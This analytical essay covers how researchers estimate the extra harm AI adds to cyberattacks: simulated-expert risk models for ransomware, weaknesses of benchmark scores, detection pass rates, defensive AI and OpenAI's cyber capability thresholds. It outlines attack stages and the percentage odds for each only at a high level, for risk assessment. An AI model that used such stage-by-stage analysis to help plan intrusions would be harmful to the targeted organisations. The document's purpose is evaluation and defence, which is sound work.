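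Collecting estimates from human experts for every scenario would have taken too long, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the model first identifies the abilities the benchmark task requires and then estimates the probability. Only the ransomware scenario has estimates from both human and simulated experts.

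### Carrying the uncertainty through

Murray and colleagues turn each estimator's range into a probability distribution. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer program repeatedly draws one value for every factor and multiplies the values. Each round uses only one estimator's judgements, so if an expert is pessimistic about several factors, the result reflects that pessimism about all of them.

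The table shows the ransomware steps that the simulated experts re-estimated, with 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets. The researchers kept the baseline estimates for the other four steps because each step's chance of success was already at least 85%.

| Step | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First access | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) |
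| Gaining wider permissions | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) |
| Moving to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) |

None of the most likely values rises by more than 11 percentage points, but together the increases multiply the chance of success by about 1.6. This figure is rough because the simulation uses the whole distributions, not just the most likely values. The ranges are much wider than the gains. For running malicious code, the lower end falls from 20% to 10%, so the estimate allows for AI making this step harder.

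The uncertainty grows when the program multiplies all the estimates together. With AI, the simulated experts' estimates put annual harm between about $9 million at the 5th percentile and $1.7 billion at the 95th, roughly 200 times as much. When the program uses the human experts' estimates, the average harm is higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of very bad outcomes pulls it up. Quoting the average without the range would hide most of what the risk model shows.

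### What the risk models find

Expected harm was higher with the AI of 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. The reasons varied, and in some scenarios the chance of success alone would have given the wrong answer.

In one scenario, small groups buy stolen passwords, copy an organisation's data and demand money. AI didn't improve their chance of success, but expected harm still rose, partly because this scenario had one of the largest increases in the number of attacks. When the scenario was ransomware against large companies, AI improved the attackers' chance of success but expected harm fell, partly because the simulated experts' estimates reflected the possibility that AI might mislead attackers when they set the ransom.

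All four factors fell for espionage by the most capable attackers, but some of this decline may come from how the simulated experts stated their ranges.

Murray and colleagues also estimated expected harm if AI could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks, and it rose further. They don't recommend basing decisions on any of these exact numbers. They think the results are more useful for comparing risks and finding disagreements, which seems right given the weaknesses below.

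### What a benchmark score leaves out

The weakest step in the estimate is the one from a benchmark score to success against a real victim. No data connect the two, so the estimators have to guess how well solving a prepared exercise predicts breaking into a company that may have people watching its network.

The scores also lose information before the estimators see them. The best AI system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, starting with the easiest. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. They then found how many tasks, counting up from the easiest, have ranks that add up to no more than 113:

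$$1 + 2 + \dots + 14 = 105$$

The estimators therefore had to assume that the AI could solve all of the 14 easiest tasks, but it had solved only two of them, plus three much harder ones. Language models also ranked the tasks by difficulty, although a human expert checked part of the ranking.

The benchmarks sometimes have little to do with the step being estimated. Neither benchmark tests phishing, so amateur phishing, the scenario with the largest estimated gain, is scored on other skills. Murray and colleagues used Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well attackers can encrypt files, but they acknowledge that it is a poor fit. A company's decision to pay probably depends more on its backups, finances and insurance.

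With the benchmarks, researchers can estimate the harm from a newer AI by entering its score, without repeating the interviews. This stops working once an AI solves the hardest tasks, because any better AI then gets the same estimate.

Uplift trials could test how well estimators turn benchmark scores into predictions. Before a trial reports its results, researchers could show estimators the AI's scores and ask them how many participants will succeed with and without the AI. If the predictions are consistently wrong, the estimates for real attacks deserve even less trust.

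### Language models as stand-in experts

In the one scenario where comparison is possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These errors compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put both the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker 70% below the human figures, the product would be 9% as large. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in harm could therefore differ more than tenfold.

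This doesn't prove that the humans were right. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every difficulty level. But agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence too, because all five are the same language model with different instructions.

If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as that of

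$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, five simulated experts are worth 1.2 independent ones. Fifty would still be worth only 1.2, so paying for more of them would hardly help. Using language models from different companies might help more, if their mistakes differ.

The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though their instructions specified that it could also solve all the easier ones. They can cheaply produce first estimates for human experts to correct, but those estimates shouldn't be final for any factor that matters to a decision.

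### Where detection data enter

A smaller example with invented numbers shows how much a detection study can contribute. The attack in this example has three steps: gaining initial access, running a payload without security software stopping it, and completing the theft. Each percentage applies only to attempts that got through the previous step.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
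| Attempts | 100 | 180 | 1.80 |
| First access | 10% | 15% | 1.50 |
| Pass rate | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Completion | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Expected successes | 1.5 | 3.375 | 2.25 |

As in the earlier example about volume and quality, the payloads are worse but more attacks succeed. Here, though, some of the increase comes from better access, perhaps through more convincing emails.

Detection data enter only through the pass rate. With the other numbers fixed, the uplift disappears when

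$$180 \times 0.15 \times p \times 0.50 = 1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 11\%$$

For AI to give the attacker no advantage, the pass rate would have to fall from 30% to about 11%, with security software stopping roughly 89% of working payloads instead of 70%. Each percentage point of pass rate adds 0.135 successes. If tests put the rate between 15% and 40%, the attacker would have between 2.0 and 5.4 successes, which is 1.35 to 3.6 times as many as without AI.

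The other factors are uncertain too. Suppose the 95% ranges are 1.0 to 3.2 for the ratio of attempts, 1.0 to 2.25 for first access and 0.5 to 1.4 for the pass rate, and that the errors are independent. The range for the total uplift is then about 0.9 to 5.4. A detection study that removed all doubt about the pass rate would narrow it only to about 1.1 to 4.6. That would be enough to conclude that AI helps this attacker, but not whether it helps a little or a lot.

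The pass rate also has to apply to the computers that attackers reach, which are probably less well protected than those of an EDR vendor's customers.

In the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues, detection mainly affects the chance of running malicious code, which they put at 50%. They base this figure on the share of companies with advanced detection software, how easily malware can be disguised from signature detection, and the lack of staff to answer alerts. They didn't derive it from a malware test, so better detection tests could improve the estimate. Detection also affects later steps, such as moving to other machines, so entering a pass rate for the whole attack could count the same detections twice.

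### Which study supplies each factor

No single kind of study can fill in the whole risk model.

| Factor | Most useful evidence | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Matched records from AI providers and investigators | No good data |
| Attempts per attacker | Campaign records that include failures | No good data |
| First access | Randomised trials and incident-response records | Some trial data, little from real attacks |
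| Pass rate | Tests that run matched AI-written and human-written malware, checked against telemetry | Good data for ordinary malware, little for AI-written malware |
| Completion | Trials and simulated networks with active defenders | Good data on undefended exercises only |
| Harm per success | Victim surveys, insurance claims and payment records | Baseline data that vary widely, almost nothing on AI's effect |

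The data is worst for the factors that determine attack volume, and more tests of malware quality won't improve it. In the worked example, AI changes the number of attempts more than it changes any other factor.

Harm per success is also hard to estimate because ransom payments can change sharply within a year. According to surveys that Murray and colleagues cite, the average payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in that time. A change of that size could easily hide an effect of AI, so researchers would need to compare attacks with and without AI from the same period instead of comparing one year's losses with the next.

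### When defenders use AI too

Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because they think attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. If defenders catch up, the study's estimates of AI's total effect on harm will be too high.

In the worked example, suppose defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, which cuts first access by a third, and to respond to alerts, which cuts completion by a fifth. Both cuts apply whether or not the attacker uses AI.

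| Expected successes | Attacker without AI | Attacker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders without AI | 1.5 | 3.375 |
| Defenders with AI | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The attacker's uplift is 2.25 in both rows, but the net effect of AI on both sides is a rise from 1.5 to 1.8, a factor of 1.2. Successful attacks can therefore rise only slightly even when uplift is large, provided defenders have improved as well. Taking away the attacker's AI would prevent more than half of the remaining successes, so the small rise doesn't show that the AI is harmless.

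The average also obscures differences in how much organisations benefit from defensive AI. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite and had it fixed before release. But many organisations with weak security increase their spending only after an attack. If a quarter of the attempts in the example target organisations that use AI for defence, the expected number of successes is 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 3.375, or about 3.0, which is still twice the original number. Attackers may also shift to organisations without AI defences, which would raise the total further.

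Murphy and Stone also cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. The extra spending tends to favour the attacker at first, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Once both are investing heavily, further spending tends to favour the defender, who can eventually find most of the flaws. If AI acts like extra investment, it could make the best-defended companies safer and everyone else less safe.

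### How OpenAI sets its thresholds

AI developers have to make decisions before anyone can reliably estimate harm, so they typically use thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two for hacking. A model can reach High by automating an attack from end to end, and Critical by carrying out the attacks on hardened systems described in the previous section.

OpenAI doesn't release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards.

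Benchmark scores directly influence these decisions. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity risk, although nobody had shown that attackers' success had also nearly tripled.

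The decision about Astra in August 2026 drew on both internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on this evidence, the company couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called the evidence preliminary but gave it as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment during training.

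Acting on preliminary evidence can be sensible because unnecessary safeguards may cost far less than the harm from not having necessary ones. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model is Critical. They are worth having if the chance that it is Critical exceeds 2%. A developer doesn't need a precise uplift estimate to make that decision, and reports of crude malware made with older models should hardly affect it.

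However, these thresholds are a poor measure of harm. They specify no baseline, so a model could cross one while adding little to what attackers can already do. A model could also stay below both and still help thousands of amateurs write phishing emails. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to uplift because its definition of cyber risk includes significantly lower barriers to entry and significantly greater impact. In a risk model, lower barriers correspond roughly to more attackers, and greater impact to more harm per successful attack.

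Murray and colleagues object that a developer using thresholds can't tell how much a safeguard reduces risk, because the developer never measures the risk. This is fair, but their own risk estimates aren't ready to replace thresholds. For now, a developer could use capability tests to decide when to add safeguards, and a risk model to decide which steps of an attack the safeguards should target.

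The thresholds may also change. The version with these rules dates from April 2025 (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anyone who calls a model "High" or "Critical" should therefore say which version they are using.

### A reporting template

A reader can check a claim about AI malware by filling in seven items. The table shows them filled in for Ars Technica's November 2025 headline, which claimed that five AI-developed malware families "fail to work" and "are easily detected".

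| Item | What to report | The headline's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The narrowest statement that the evidence supports | Google judged that one of the five, PROMPTFLUX, couldn't compromise a device or network |
| Attacker | Who used the AI, and how skilled they were | Unknown for PROMPTFLUX; the others include a state-backed group's tool and a university prototype |
| Baseline | What the same attacker could do without this AI | None |
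| Model and date | The exact AI model, its release date and the date of the sample | PROMPTFLUX called Gemini 1.5 Flash, from May 2024; Google identified the malware in June 2025 |
| Detection conditions | Products, settings, samples, dates, and whether the malware ran | None from Google; an outside commentator gave VirusTotal counts for two other families |
| Uncertainty | The range of the estimate, and how the researchers chose the samples | No estimate of uplift; Google chose the five families for their novel use of AI |
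| Retest date | When to repeat the study | Already overdue at publication, because the AI model was well over a year old |

A headline that fits this evidence would be "Unfinished malware that used a small 2024 AI model couldn't break into a device".
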